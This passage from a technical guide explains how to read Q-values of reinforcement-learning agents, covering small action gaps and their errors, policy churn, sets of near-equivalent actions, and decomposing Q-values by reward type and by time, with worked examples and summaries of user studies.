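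A reviewer who compares two agents should divide each gap by the agent's time step. On an Atari display, a gap is usually the expected return lost by holding the joystick the wrong way for a fifteenth of a second, because the agent chooses an action every four frames and the game runs at 60 frames per second. A gap of 0.01 therefore corresponds to 0.15 per second.

The reviewer should also check whether the designer adjusted the discount factor γ for how often the agent acts. At γ = 0.99, rewards more than about 100 steps away have little effect. A hundred steps last ten seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second, but two seconds for one that acts 50 times a second. With the same γ, the faster robot's Q-value gaps may therefore leave out consequences that the slower robot's gaps include.

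### Equal averages with unequal risks

A Q-value is an average, so two actions can have a small gap but very different possible returns, even when the gap is accurate and the agent makes the choice only once. Suppose one action always returns 1.0, while the other returns 1.21 with probability 0.9 and −0.9 with probability 0.1. The second action's average return is 0.9 × 1.21 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.999, so the gap is 0.001.

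| | Sure action | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Standard deviation of the return | 0 | 0.63 |
| Chance of a negative return | 0% | 10% |
| Average of the worst tenth of returns | 1.0 | −0.9 |

An agent that maximises average return chooses the sure action, whose Q-value is only slightly higher. If the gamble's better outcome were 1.22, its Q-value would be 1.008 and the agent would take the gamble every time. That would be correct for the reward it was given, but a reviewer may still find one failure in ten unacceptable.

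A distributional critic makes the difference visible because it estimates the probabilities of many possible returns instead of a single average. In training, it takes the estimated distribution for the next state, multiplies each return by γ, adds the reward just received, and moves its current estimate towards the result. A display can draw a small histogram beside each action, with the Q-value marked as its average. The laundry-folding robot's critic already outputs a distribution over 201 ranges of return, but for each state rather than each action.

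The histogram also has errors, and they are worst for rare disasters. If an action leads to disaster once in 1,000 times and the agent has tried it 1,000 times, there is a 37% chance that the training data contain no example, in which case the histogram would make the action look safe.

The spread also doesn't measure how accurate the network's estimates are. A narrow histogram means that the estimated returns vary little, but it can still be centered on the wrong value, so it needs testing like any other estimate.

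### When the gap is smaller than the error

*Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) explains why agents often perform almost perfectly even though their Q-values are far from correct. In a state with two actions, if each estimate is off by at most ε, the estimates can reverse the order of the actions only if the true gap is at most 2ε. With a true gap of 0.10, errors of up to 0.04 cannot reverse the order. Errors of 0.06 could if one estimate is too high and the other too low, but the agent would then lose only 0.10 on that decision.

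Farahmand illustrates this with an agent that walks along a chain of 500 states at γ = 0.95. Over k rounds of computation, the error in the Q-values shrank in proportion to 0.95^k, and the loss in performance shrank roughly as 0.95^(1.85k). At those rates, 50 rounds would cut the error to about 8% of its initial size and the loss to under 1%.

The general theorem, which covers problems with two actions, depends on how common small gaps are. If the probability of a gap between 0 and t is at most c·t^ζ, then

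$$\text{loss} \le 2^{1+\zeta}\, c\, C\, \varepsilon^{1+\zeta}$$

A larger ζ means fewer near-ties. Halving the worst error cuts the bound to a quarter if ζ = 1, but only to a half if ζ = 0, which assumes nothing about gaps.

C accounts for everything that happens after a mistake, and at γ = 0.99 it is at least 100. A small gap therefore means a small loss for a single decision, but repeated mistakes can still add up to a very large loss.

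The corridor gives an extreme example. Suppose the Q-values are exact everywhere except in the cell 20 steps from the goal, where the value of going forward is 0.009 too low and the value of going back is 0.009 too high. Together these errors exceed the gap of 0.016, so the agent steps back. There its values are correct, so it steps forward into the faulty cell, then back again. An agent that always takes its top-rated action stays in this loop forever and loses the whole 0.818 because of two errors that are each about 1% of the value. Occasional random moves would eventually free it.

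Only the error in the difference between the two Q-values matters here. If both are 0.2 too high, the gap is still exact. If each has a typical error of 0.05 and the errors are independent, the difference has a typical error of 0.071. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference's typical error falls to 0.022. A calibration plot can't distinguish these cases, so the reviewer has to measure the returns of both actions with the branching test described earlier.

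A reader who knows the typical error of the difference can easily interpret the gap between two actions. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the displayed values rank the two actions correctly 84% of the time when the true gap equals the typical error. This rises to 98% when the gap is twice the typical error and falls to 54%, barely better than chance, when the gap is a tenth of it. A reader shown 9.84 for one action and 9.66 for another cannot judge the difference without knowing the typical error.

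### How often the preferred action flips in training

A reviewer without a simulator can get a rough idea of the noise from the training run. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) counted how often a single training update changes an agent's top-rated action. They compared the network with a copy one update older, using states from the agent's stored experience in 15 Atari games. In a typical run of a deep Q-network, the top action changed in about 10% of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates this much change would take, the median answer was 1,000.

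At that rate, ten million updates change the top action in each state a million times on average. Late in training on Pong, the top action still changed in about 5% of states per update, even though the agent's play was arguably optimal and its score had stopped changing.

Schaul and colleagues tested whether the agent was just switching between joystick movements that do the same thing. Most of the flips were not between equivalent actions, and giving the agents extra redundant actions hardly changed the rate. Smaller gaps went with more flips, and advantage learning, which widens the gaps, reduced the flipping substantially. They think the most likely cause is that every noisy update to a deep network changes its output in all states, including those the update wasn't meant to change. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) adds that changes in the values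 and in the policy then affect each other as training goes on.

An agent can change its preferred action so often and still play well because, as Schaul and colleagues point out, many different policies can have the same value. Moving up and then left may lead to the same place as moving left and then up, and a direction chosen while the character is falling may have no effect. So a flip is only weak evidence that the choice matters, though it is good evidence that the agent's ranking is unstable.

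A deployed agent usually has fixed weights, so its preferred action in a given state no longer changes. But when the top two Q-values are close, that preference may depend on when training stopped. A reviewer can test this by loading ten or so copies of the network saved near the end of training and counting how many rank the same action first. If six rank left first and four rank right first, the reviewer shouldn't use the displayed gap to explain the decision. Agreement among all ten is less informative than a split, because the copies share many errors.

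### Putting gaps on a screen

Small gaps are hard to see on a display of raw Q-values, because differences between states take up most of the scale. Suppose a designer colours every Q-value in the corridor on one scale of 256 shades from 0 to 1. Cells near the goal look very different from cells far away, but the Q-values for forward and back in the same cell are only about four shades apart. If the agent acts ten times as often, the two values differ by less than half a shade and will often look identical. The coloured swatches in PolicyExplainer have the same weakness.

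Showing advantages puts the gaps between actions on their own scale, which should be the same for every state. If the software stretches the colours to fit each state separately, a gap of 0.0001 looks as large as a gap of 1. The reviewer still needs to see V beside the advantages.

Dividing the gap between two actions by its typical error shows how reliable their ranking is. If the ratio is below 1, the estimates can't determine which action is better. The error has to be estimated, and an estimate from several similar networks will probably be too small. The ratio doesn't measure how much the choice matters. It is 10 for a gap of 0.001 with an error of 0.0001, which may be trivial, and only 1 for a gap of 0.5 with an error of 0.5, which could be serious.

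The most direct remedy is to run both actions from the same state in a simulator and show the returns, but the number of runs grows quickly as the gap shrinks. If σ is the standard deviation of the difference in return between paired runs, measuring a gap g with a standard error of half its size takes

$$n = \frac{4\sigma^2}{g^2}$$

pairs of runs. For the sure action and the gamble, σ is 0.63 and g is 0.001, so n is about 1.6 million. Fortunately, the reviewer doesn't need to measure that gap. Fifty runs of the gamble have a 99.5% chance of including at least one loss of 0.9, which is the more useful thing to know.

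The reviewer can also use runs to answer the question about repetition, by forcing the lower-rated action for more than one step. In the corridor, forcing "back" for ten steps before the policy resumes lowers the return by 0.149, nine times the displayed gap. For a robot, a second or two is a sensible length to try first.

### When near-equal actions are interchangeable

A small gap between two actions' Q-values often means that the actions are about equally good. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) point out that many healthcare actions may have nearly the same effect on a reward such as survival. A display that shows only the top-rated treatment hides this. They therefore train an agent to output a set of near-equivalent treatments, and the clinician chooses among them based on factors the reward leaves out, such as side effects and patient preferences.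 In tests on simulated problems and a real clinical task, the method found meaningful near-equivalent actions.

When two actions have nearly equal Q-values, showing a person both options is better than forcing a ranking. The small gap means only that the actions are close in expected reward. Two drone routes with similar values may still pass over very different places, and a person who sees both routes can take that into account.

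However, using a set doesn't stop small losses from adding up over repeated choices. Suppose a designer includes every action whose Q-value is within 2% of the best. In every cell of the corridor, the Q-value of stepping back is 1.99% below the best, so stepping back would always be in the set, and someone who always chose it would never arrive. If a patient needs ten treatment decisions and each set allows a loss of 0.02 in the chance of survival, choosing the worst permitted option every time could lower that chance by 0.2.

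A cautious designer can compute the Q-values on the assumption that the person will choose the worst member of every later set:

$$Q_w(s,a) = r + \gamma \min_{a' \in \text{set}(s')} Q_w(s',a')$$

If the sets in the corridor include stepping back, the resulting values are zero everywhere, and the designer can see that the tolerance is too large.

Other sets reflect a lack of evidence. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) argues that when treatments have statistically indistinguishable outcomes, or no effect at all, recommending only one is somewhat arbitrary and undermines clinicians' trust. Its two methods recommend a set of treatments, and the size of the set shows how ambiguous the recommendation is. One method extends "learning to defer", in which a system passes difficult cases to a person. The other builds on conformal prediction, which uses separate data to decide how large a set must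 be to contain the right answer with a chosen frequency. This is harder than usual here because nobody observes which treatment would have been best for a patient who received only one. The paper tests its methods on data from trauma care and in-vitro fertilisation.

A reviewer needs to know why two actions are in the same set. If the gap between their values is 0.001, they are almost certainly close in value when the error on that gap is 0.0002, but one may be far better when the error is 0.3. The clinician can choose freely in the first case but needs more evidence in the second, so the display should label the two cases differently, perhaps as "equivalent" and "undecided".

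### A procedure for a small gap

1. Put the gap in usable units. Divide it by the agent's time step, and undo any method that widened the gaps in training.
2. Compare the gap with the typical error of the difference between the two Q-values. If it is less than about twice that error, treat the order as undecided. Without a simulator, check whether copies of the network from late in training agree on the top action.
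3. Find out how often the agent faces the same choice. If the state barely changes from one step to the next, or the agent keeps returning to it, force the lower-rated action for a second or two, and then at every opportunity, and measure the loss each time.
4. Look at the spread of returns for both actions. If the critic gives only averages, run each action 30 to 50 times and look at the worst results. This can miss disasters rarer than about one in 20.
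5. If the actions still look equivalent, show them as a set and let a person choose. If the order is undecided, record that and collect more evidence before relying on either action. If repetition or risk separates them, report that difference in place of the gap.

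## Breaking a Q-value down by type of reward

Two actions can have nearly equal Q-values for different reasons. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route through a busy lobby or a longer one through a service passage. Its designer rewards deliveries and penalises energy use and collisions. The numbers below are invented.

| Reward type | Lobby | Service passage | Lobby minus passage |
|---|---|---|---|
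| Delivery | 9.0 | 6.5 | +2.5 |
| Energy | −1.0 | −2.6 | +1.6 |
| Collision | −4.1 | −0.1 | −4.0 |
| Total (Q-value) | 3.9 | 3.8 | +0.1 |

The breakdown shows that the robot prefers the lobby even though the expected collision penalty is 41 times as large there. If each collision carries a penalty of 100, and ignoring discounting, the robot expects about four collisions per 100 trips through the lobby and one per 1,000 through the passage. A reviewer who saw only the totals might treat the routes as interchangeable.

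Reward decomposition splits a Q-value into one part for each type of reward, and the parts add up to the Q-value. The usual display shows a small bar for each type of reward beside each action.

### Why the parts add up

The designer first writes the reward as a sum of named types, c:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a)$$

A return is a discounted sum of rewards, so it comes out the same whether one adds up each type separately or all of them together. The average of a sum also equals the sum of the averages. For any fixed policy π, therefore,

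$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_c Q^\pi_c(s,a)$$

where Q_c counts only rewards of type c. This holds even when the types are related, for example because a robot that hits someone also delivers late. The agent learns one Q-function per type, adds them up for each action, and takes the action with the highest total.

The parts add up to the true Q-value only if they all describe the same policy. Each one must therefore learn from the action that the whole agent would take next:

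$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^+), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

The arrow means "moves towards". If the target for each type instead used that type's own best next action, as in r_c + γ max Q_c(s′,a′), the parts would be based on futures that can't all happen. Suppose the agent can go left for gold worth 10 or right for treasure worth 10, and either choice ends the episode. The gold part would be based on going left and the treasure part on going right, so they would add up to 20, although the agent can collect only 10.

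*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) shows the effect of this on an agent trained with HRA, the tempting rule, which other researchers had developed to speed up learning. The agent was tested in Cliffworld, a small grid with gold, treasure, a monster and cliffs. When it stood directly below a treasure worth 15, it kept walking into an adjacent wall until the episode ended.

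The parts explain this odd behaviour. Taking the treasure ends the episode, so that action gets 15 for treasure and 0 for gold. Walking into the wall leaves the agent where it was, so the treasure part is the value of taking the treasure one step later, 0.99 × 15 = 14.85, and the gold part is the estimated value of going to the gold. The delay lowers the treasure part by only 0.15, so any gold estimate above 0.15 gives the wall the higher total. The agent then faces the same comparison on the next step.

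Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, with the correct rule, every part converges to its true value under the best policy. The proof covers problems small enough for the agent to store a separate estimate for every state and action, and there is no such guarantee when a neural network estimates the values.

### From subagents to reasons

Reward decomposition began as a way of building agents. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) proposed an agent made of subagents, each with its own reward function. The subagents report their Q-values to an arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest sum. Russell and Zimdars found that the whole agent learns the best policy if each subagent uses SARSA, which learns from the action actually taken next. Q-learning gives a worse result because each subagent learns as if its own best action will be taken next,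 even though the arbitrator may pick a different one.

Fifteen years later, Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018) used the parts to explain decisions in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. Their agent has 100 steps to collect fruit on a grid where lightning strikes at random and ends the game. They defined nine reward types, one for each of eight fruits and one for lightning. To explain why the agent prefers one action to another, they calculate the difference between the two actions' Q-values for each reward type, as in the last column of the robot's table.

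Nine differences are a lot to read, so Erwig and colleagues also defined a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. In one state, moving right had four disadvantages compared with moving up, totaling 0.20. Three fruits with a combined advantage of 0.22 were enough to outweigh them. When moving right was compared with moving left, a single fruit's advantage of 0.14 outweighed disadvantages of about 0.12. Over all pairs of actions, one reward type was enough in the vast majority of cases.

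Juozapaitis and colleagues extended the definition to include the disadvantages that matter most. Write Δ_c for the difference in type c between the preferred action and the alternative. The procedure is:

1. Add up the sizes of all the negative differences. Call the total d.
2. Sort the positive differences from largest to smallest, and take them in order until their sum exceeds d. These are the critical advantages.
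3. Leave out the smallest of the critical advantages, and call the sum of the others v.
4. Take the negative differences in order of size until they exceed v. These are the critical disadvantages, and they show why the agent needed every one of its critical advantages.

For the robot, d is 4.0. Faster delivery contributes only 2.5, so the explanation must also include the energy saving, which brings the total to 4.1. Without the energy saving, v is 2.5, and the collision penalty of 4.0 exceeds it. The explanation is therefore "Faster delivery and lower energy use together outweigh a higher collision penalty." This includes all three reward types, so it is no shorter than the full list. Explanations tend to be longer when the two actions' Q-values are closer.

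When a decision is close, the reviewer can also use the parts to choose which estimate to test first. If the robot has underestimated the lobby's collision penalty by 0.2, or about 5%, it should have taken the passage.

### Faults that developers found

Juozapaitis and colleagues also split the reward in Lunar Lander, a standard exercise in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently. The agent receives 100 for a safe landing and −100 for a crash. It also receives small penalties for using fuel and several shaping rewards, such as those for approaching the landing pad and slowing down.

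Two of their agents learned to land consistently, but the parts showed that the shaping rewards drove nearly all of their decisions. Even close to the pad, where crashing should have been the main concern, the critical reasons were speed and distance to the pad. Potential-based shaping adds the same amount to every action's Q-value in a state, so its bars should cancel when a reviewer compares two actions. If they don't, either the shaping isn't of that safe kind or the estimates are wrong.

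Some parts of the HRA agent's Q-values were impossible, with huge positive values for reward types that could only be penalties. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. Early in training, it accidentally produced small positive values, which grew as the network learned from its own mistaken estimates.

A program can automatically check whether the Q-value for each type of reward is within its possible range. If a type's reward always lies between −1 and 0, its Q-value at γ = 0.99 must lie between −100 and 0. Checking only the combined Q-value is much weaker, because real penalties in one type can offset a large positive error in another.

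### Testing the bars on people without AI training

Developers know what their reward types mean and roughly what to expect from them. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested the bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom was a computer science major or had taken an AI course. The researchers built a simplified real-time strategy game for the study, and 78% of the participants had played games of that kind for at least ten hours.

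At each decision, the agent had to attack an object in one of four quadrants of the map. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies, and lost points if it or its allies suffered damage. There were six reward types, one for damage and one for destruction for each of three kinds of object: enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. The agent had a separate network for each type.

Anderson and colleagues compared four conditions. The control group saw only the game and the score, while the other groups also saw reward bars, saliency maps or both. For each of the same 14 decisions, participants first predicted what the agent would attack, then saw what it did along with any explanation their group received. The bars could therefore help with a prediction only through what participants had learned from earlier decisions.

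After the last decision, participants described how the agent made its choices. Anderson and colleagues scored the descriptions on four basic concepts, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score, with small adjustments for extra insights and errors.

| Comparison of description scores | p-value |
|---|---|
| Everyone who saw bars against everyone who didn't | .0123 |
| Everyone who saw saliency maps against everyone who didn't | .0858 |
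| Both displays against the control group | .005 |

People who saw bars gave significantly better descriptions, but some of them also had saliency maps. Only the group with both displays did significantly better than the control group. The p-values may also be a little too small, because Anderson and colleagues assigned conditions to whole sessions but analyzed the 124 people as independent.

No group steadily improved at predicting the agent's next action. The display that helped varied by decision. At decision 4, the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of protecting an ally, and 77% of participants predicted incorrectly. Of those who predicted correctly, 68% had seen bars.

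At decision 10, everyone who had seen only the reward bars was wrong. The agent chose a fort that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of three similar enemies, mainly because of the agent's own health. Reward bars show what the agent expects to gain or lose, but not which facts about the situation led to that estimate. Some people with both displays worked it out from the saliency maps, but no group beat random guessing on this decision.

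More information sometimes made people worse at predicting what the agent would do. At decisions 6, 9 and 11, the group with both displays predicted least accurately and the control group most accurately. At decision 6, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health, a choice that people in the control group could guess with a simple rule. Some people with both displays tried to take everything into account and abandoned the right answer.

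At every decision, the two displays together also added more time, relative to the control group, than the sum of what each added alone. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others. The group with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups combined. The later journal version, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), describes the mental load of the combined display as disproportionately high. It suggests offering explanations on demand, which would suit an auditor who needs to see a Q-value's parts for only a few puzzling decisions.

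### Penalties for mistakes the agent no longer made

The study's most useful finding for an auditor was an error in the agent. In many states, the bars for damage to friendly forts were strongly negative even for actions that attacked an enemy, although the trained agent never seemed to attack an ally unless it had no other choice.

Anderson and colleagues traced the discrepancy to SARSA, whose estimates include the effects of random moves made during training. Their agent chose at random on nine in ten decisions at the start of training and on one in ten by the end. Some of those random moves hit allies, and the resulting penalties stayed in the estimates even after the researchers switched the random moves off.

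A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose hitting an ally costs 100 and half the objects on every map are allies. An agent that acts at random on one decision in ten loses 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 per decision on average. At the study's discount factor of 0.9, the penalties from all later decisions in a long game come to

$$5 \times (0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots) = 5 \times 9 = 45$$

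The display would show −45 for friendly damage beside every action, while the agent on the screen would lose nothing.

In this example, a display of totals wouldn't show the 45 separately. A chart of the differences between two actions wouldn't show it either, because it is the same for both and cancels. The reviewer can see it only in each action's own bars, so an audit shouldn't rely on the difference chart alone.

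The error may also have affected the agent's behavior. An agent that overestimates the penalties from staying alive will overvalue an early death. The participant with the highest description score thought the agent had come to value its own destruction because living longer would mean more damage to its allies.

Eight of the 124 participants mentioned the mistaken penalties. All eight had seen the bars, and they made up about one in eight of the participants who had. Others may have noticed the penalties without mentioning them, since participants were asked only for a general description. One of the eight suggested that the agent was afraid of a map with four friendly forts. This describes the symptom well but not the cause, which nobody could have found without knowing how the agent had trained.

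Reducing the random moves further wouldn't solve the problem. As Juozapaitis and colleagues point out, the bars also cover actions that the agent doesn't prefer, and it has to keep trying those to learn what they are worth. Their rule avoids this problem because it always assumes that the next action will be the one with the highest total Q-value, however often the agent explores. The size of the error also depends on the task. In Cliffworld, the parts learned with SARSA ended up very close to the true values.

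An auditor can find prediction errors by comparing predicted and achieved returns for each type of reward, as long as the log records rewards by type. In the example, this comparison would show a predicted return of −45 for friendly damage and an achieved return of 0. Comparing only totals is riskier, because an overestimate for one type can cancel an underestimate for another.

### Bars for selected moments

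The bars explain one decision at a time, so someone still has to choose which decisions to explain. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) combined the bars with HIGHLIGHTS, which picks states where the choice of action matters most. They trained four agents to drive on a motorway and three to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with different priorities. Participants saw states picked by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without bars, and judged which of two reward types an agent prioritized. After screening, the studies had 127 and 159 participants.

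Bars significantly improved participants' answers in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS made a significant difference only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only for participants who didn't see bars. Septon and colleagues argue that combining the two helps when an agent's priorities are close. Their main example is a driving agent that earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes.

| Moments shown | Right answers without bars | Right answers with bars |
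|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 44% |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 26% | 55% |

The evidence for the combination is weak because the 95% confidence intervals for 55% (41% to 69%) and 44% (34% to 54%) overlap considerably. The benefit of the bars themselves is much clearer.

However, the task suited the bars very well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. In Ms. Pac-Man, they decided what each agent preferred partly by looking at its Q-values, the same numbers the bars display. A participant could often find the right answer by picking the tallest bar.

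The agents had also trained with HRA, the rule that sent the Cliffworld agent into the wall. Each bar therefore estimated what the agent could collect if it maximized only that type of reward. Someone could read the bars and answer every question correctly, yet still be wrong about the rewards the agent would earn.

### Newer ways of using the parts

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* later showed how to build this breakdown into a broad class of actor-critic methods. The critic in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) has one output for each reward type and computes a separate advantage for each. When two types would push the policy in opposite directions, training adjusts the update from the one with lower priority. A reviewer could use such a critic to plot a value curve for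 each reward type, but not to compare actions.

Some critics are split into parts that don't sum to the Q-value. *Compositional Learning for Modular Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Networks* (2025) describes a system for managing mobile networks in which separate sub-critics predict measures such as throughput and delay. A neural network can then combine these predictions into a Q-value. Each prediction may be easy to understand, but the reviewer can't explain a choice by subtracting one action's predictions from another's, and minimal sufficient explanations don't apply.

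*Strategy Masking* (2025) uses the parts to control the agent. Each part gives the expected value of a particular behaviour, and the user can hide some parts from the agent when it makes a decision. Hiding the energy part from the delivery robot would leave 4.9 for the lobby and 6.4 for the passage, so the robot would switch routes. The remaining parts would still describe the robot's old policy, so the developer should measure or relearn them before anyone uses them to judge the new behaviour.

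Bars can be hard to interpret when each action is tiny, such as a slight turn of one joint. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) addresses the ambiguity of single-step explanations by using more abstract actions. It also gives a language model access to the decomposed values so that the model can extend the explanation. The model's wording then needs checking against the bars, because a fluent explanation can still get the numbers wrong.

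### Who names the types

Someone has to list the types of reward before the agent can learn a value for each, and the display can show only the types on that list. If the delivery robot's reward contains nothing about frightening pedestrians, the display will have no bar for it, however often the robot frightens them. The bars also don't show when each reward would arrive, because that requires splitting the Q-value by time.

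*TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite a reward function's code so that the reward is split into named components. A reviewer should run the original and rewritten code on recorded episodes and check that the components add up to the original reward at every step. The new code doesn't provide Q-values for the components. A developer can learn these afterwards while keeping the agent's policy fixed, but these are separate estimates, and their sum may differ from the Q-value that the agent used to choose its action.

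The names also affect what a reviewer notices. Suppose the robot's designer had combined energy and collisions into one type called "operating costs".

| Reward type | Lobby | Service passage | Lobby minus passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 9.0 | 6.5 | +2.5 |
| Operating costs | −5.1 | −2.7 | −2.4 |
| Total (Q-value) | 3.9 | 3.8 | +0.1 |

Every number is as accurate as before, and the robot still takes the lobby. But faster delivery alone now outweighs the only disadvantage, so the explanation becomes "Faster delivery outweighs higher operating costs", and a reviewer would have no reason to ask about collisions. Anyone who audits an agent with reward bars should therefore get the reward code along with the display and check which events each label covers.

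## What a value says, and does not say, about the long term

A bar of 9.0 for deliveries could mean that the robot expects a reward of 10 ten steps from now, or a reward of about 25 100 steps from now. Splitting the Q-value by type of reward doesn't distinguish these cases, so the display must also split it by time. Even with both splits, the display doesn't show the route the robot is likely to take.

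### How far ahead a value reaches

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its size, and one 500 steps away for 0.7%. An agent that acts 15 times a second, the usual rate on Atari games, takes 100 steps in 6.7 seconds and 500 steps in 33 seconds. Its value therefore covers roughly the next half-minute, however long the game lasts.

People usually summarize this reach by the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Rewards after that still count towards the value. If an agent earned the same reward on every step forever, the first n steps would supply a share of 1 − γⁿ of its value, which is 63% for the first 100 steps and 90% for the first 230. The times in the table assume 15 actions a second.

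| γ | Effective horizon | Reward counts for half after | Reward counts for 1% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps (0.7 seconds) | 0.4 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| 0.95 | 20 steps (1.3 seconds) | 0.9 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 0.99 | 100 steps (6.7 seconds) | 4.6 seconds | 31 seconds |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps (67 seconds) | 46 seconds | 5 minutes |

Serious consequences can come too late to change the displayed values noticeably. Suppose an action will lose the agent 100 points one minute, or 900 steps, later. At γ = 0.99, this loss lowers the action's Q-value by 100 × 0.99^900, or about 0.01. No reviewer would notice so small a difference on a display, even if the critic were perfectly accurate.

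An agent can still pursue a distant reward when its state value is tiny. In the corridor, the state value 500 steps from the goal is 0.0066. With exact Q-values, the agent still walks forward because nothing else in the corridor earns a reward. But if the designer added an exit beside that state that gave a reward of 0.01 and ended the episode, the agent would take the exit and give up the reward of 1.

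### Splitting a Q-value by time

To show what else a single number can hide, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, describe a drone that can fly up or down. Counting the current step as step 0, the lower route has a coin worth 1 on each of steps 1 to 4. The upper route has nothing until step 4, when the drone reaches a chest worth 4. With γ = 0.95,

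$$Q(\text{down}) = 0.95 + 0.95^2 + 0.95^3 + 0.95^4 = 3.52$$

$$Q(\text{up}) = 4 \times 0.95^4 = 3.26$$

Both routes give a total reward of 4 before discounting, and the Q-values are close. But if the battery died after step 2, the drone would have two coins on the lower route and none on the upper one.

Their method, temporal reward decomposition, has the network output a list of expected rewards for each action in place of a single Q-value. The list has one entry for each of the next N steps and a last entry for everything after that:

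$$\Big(\mathbb{E}[R_t],\ \mathbb{E}[\gamma R_{t+1}],\ \dots,\ \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N-1}R_{t+N-1}],\ \mathbb{E}\big[\textstyle\sum_{i \ge N}\gamma^i R_{t+i}\big]\Big)$$

With N = 4, the list for flying down is (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) and the list for flying up is (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26). The entries in each list add up to the action's Q-value for the same reason that the parts for different reward types do. The agent adds up each list and takes the action with the highest total, so the display shows the numbers it uses to choose. A reader can't work out the list from the total, because many lists have the same total.

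This affects how the network has to learn. Towers and colleagues found that if they added up the entries and trained the total in the ordinary way, the network didn't learn the right list. The list (3.52, 0, 0, 0, 0) shows why: its total is correct, so ordinary training would leave it alone. They therefore compute a separate target for each entry:

1. In the next state, find the action whose list has the highest total, and take that list.
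2. Multiply every entry by γ.
3. Move every entry one place later, because a reward three steps from the next state is four steps from this one. Add the entry that falls off the end to the last one.
4. Put the reward just received in the first place.

Training then reduces the squared error of each entry separately. The table follows the drone's first step down.

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 and later |
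|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List in the next state | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Multiplied by 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Target for this state | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

All the entries learn from the same next action, so together they describe one possible future. Separate reward types need the same rule.

A long list needs many network outputs, so Towers and colleagues also let each entry cover a group of w steps. In groups of two, the drone's lists become (0.95, 1.76, 0.81) for down and (0, 0, 3.26) for up. A designer who wants to cover 30 steps can use 30 single entries or six groups of five, though the groups show less precisely when each reward should arrive.

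### Retraining Atari agents to output the list

Towers and colleagues did not train their Atari agents from scratch. They started with existing deep Q-networks for three games and had a new network learn from each one. The new network trained on the old agent's stored experience for a million steps, then played for four million more. Throughout, an extra term in the training objective pushed it to choose the same actions as the old agent. These are the scores for lists with N = 25:

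| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

Each retrained score comes from a single training run, so the table doesn't show that the list makes agents better. It does suggest that the list doesn't lower performance much, and longer lists did no worse in other runs. Training with the list was about 10% slower.

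The retrained network is a new agent. Its Q-values came close to the original's, but its lists describe its own expected rewards. If the original is in use, the auditor needs either to replace it with the retrained network or to check that the two agree in the situations under review.

For their displays, Towers and colleagues used N = 40 and divided out the discount. In one Space Invaders state, the list has sharp peaks 6 and 15 steps ahead, which is consistent with the player being able to shoot an alien only every so often. Predictions of later rewards are each spread over several steps, with the last spread over steps 30 to 40. Because this game has no negative rewards and training clips each reward to 1, an entry of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance of a reward on that step.

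The entries don't show how these chances are connected. Three neighbouring entries of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 could mean that the agent is sure to hit one alien and only the timing is uncertain. They could also mean that it has three independent chances, in which case it has a 29% chance of hitting nothing.

Comparing the lists for two actions can explain a gap between their Q-values. In a Seaquest state, the list for firing peaked earlier than the list for doing nothing, and the two lists matched after both peaks. Towers and colleagues infer that an agent that doesn't fire now will probably fire a moment later. The gap then comes from a short delay in firing, and a reviewer need not worry about it.

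They also computed a separate saliency map for each entry. In Breakout, the reward expected on the next step depended mostly on the image around the ball, and the reward 40 steps away depended more on the remaining bricks. This helps with the question of whether the agent expects reward for the right reasons, although they illustrate it with individual examples. (Whether people judge agents better with such lists is a matter for the user studies in the next section.)

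At 15 actions a second, forty steps last under three seconds. If rewards arrive at a steady rate and γ = 0.99, those steps supply only a third of the Q-value. The other two-thirds are in the last entry, which is as opaque as the original Q-value. Forty groups of 13 steps would cover 520 steps, or about 35 seconds, with each group lasting just under a second. Towers and colleagues leave the effect of much longer lists, and of more complex games, to later work.

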